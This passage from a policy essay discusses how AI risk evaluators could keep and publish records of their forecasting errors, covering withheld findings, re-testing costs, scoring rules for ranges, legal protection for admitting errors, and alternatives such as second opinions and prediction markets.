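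Contracts also matter, because an evaluator can't promise a complete record if the developer can veto publication. Anthropic had that right when METR reviewed its risk report. By contrast, the Code generally prevents developers from delaying the findings of certain outside evaluators by more than 30 business days.

If an evaluator reports that its tests missed a particular weapons-related skill in a model that is still available, malicious users will learn which model to try. The evaluator should withhold such details until the developer has added safeguards, but the delay can bias the record. Suppose an evaluator has missed four dangerous abilities and raised three false alarms. If it withholds three of the misses, the public will see one miss and three false alarms and will think the evaluator is too cautious. Publishing the number of withheld misses would correct that impression without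 revealing which abilities were missed.

Writing down each estimate with a date and a rule for resolving it takes little time, but re-testing takes much more. An evaluator that tests 20 models a year and re-tests five of them does 25% more testing, which would take at least five to ten weeks at METR's pace. Re-testing seems worthwhile for evaluations that decide whether a model is released, but a small group doing exploratory research should probably keep only the list of estimates.

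Finally, people may stop forecasting if they expect to be embarrassed. The American intelligence agencies stopped grading their estimates after about seven years, and Kent remembered the relief, so a voluntary record may not last. But the CBO and the OBR have published their errors for years, though the law requires the OBR to do so.

Where forecasts are compulsory, as the tier dates are for those who sign the Code, developers are more likely to become vague than to stop. A range of 2027 to 2045 will almost never be wrong. A common scoring rule for ranges meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time discourages this. It is

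score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

Lower scores are better. The 18-year range scores 18 if the outcome falls inside it. A range of 2027 to 2029 scores only 12 even if the tier arrives in 2030, one year outside it.

Lawyers may still advise companies not to admit errors that could help someone sue them. The EU Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Legislators could give bias records similar protection.

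### Alternatives to a record

Publishing wider ranges is the simplest alternative and needs no past cases, but it is an inefficient way to handle consistent bias. If an unbiased evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, a range of plus or minus 13 points around its estimate will contain the outcome 90% of the time. If its estimates are also 8 points too low on average, the range must widen to about plus or minus 18 points, and nearly all the outcomes outside that range will be above it. Raising each estimate by 8 points would let the evaluator keep the narrower range.

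A second opinion also doesn't require a track record, so it is probably the best option for a new kind of test. If two evaluators' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 8 points, averaging their estimates reduces it to less than 6. Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, so if both use the same weak tools and their estimates are 8 points too low, the average will be too. Second opinions are most useful when the evaluators use different methods and publish their disagreements.

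Prediction markets can combine many opinions, and traders who notice a source's bias can profit by correcting for it. These markets suit questions such as next year's benchmark scores. They are less suitable for confidential evaluations, because the people who know most are employees who shouldn't be trading. They are also less suitable for distant catastrophes, because traders would wait decades to be paid and might never be. Someone must also decide each market's outcome, so the problem of impartial scoring remains.

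The last alternative is to publish a corrected forecast without the record used to correct it. Corwin could publish 63% if it used its whole history, or 56% if it used only the results since July. A reader who saw only one number couldn't tell which results Corwin had used. Corwin would have to keep the record anyway to calculate the correction, so withholding it would save very little work.
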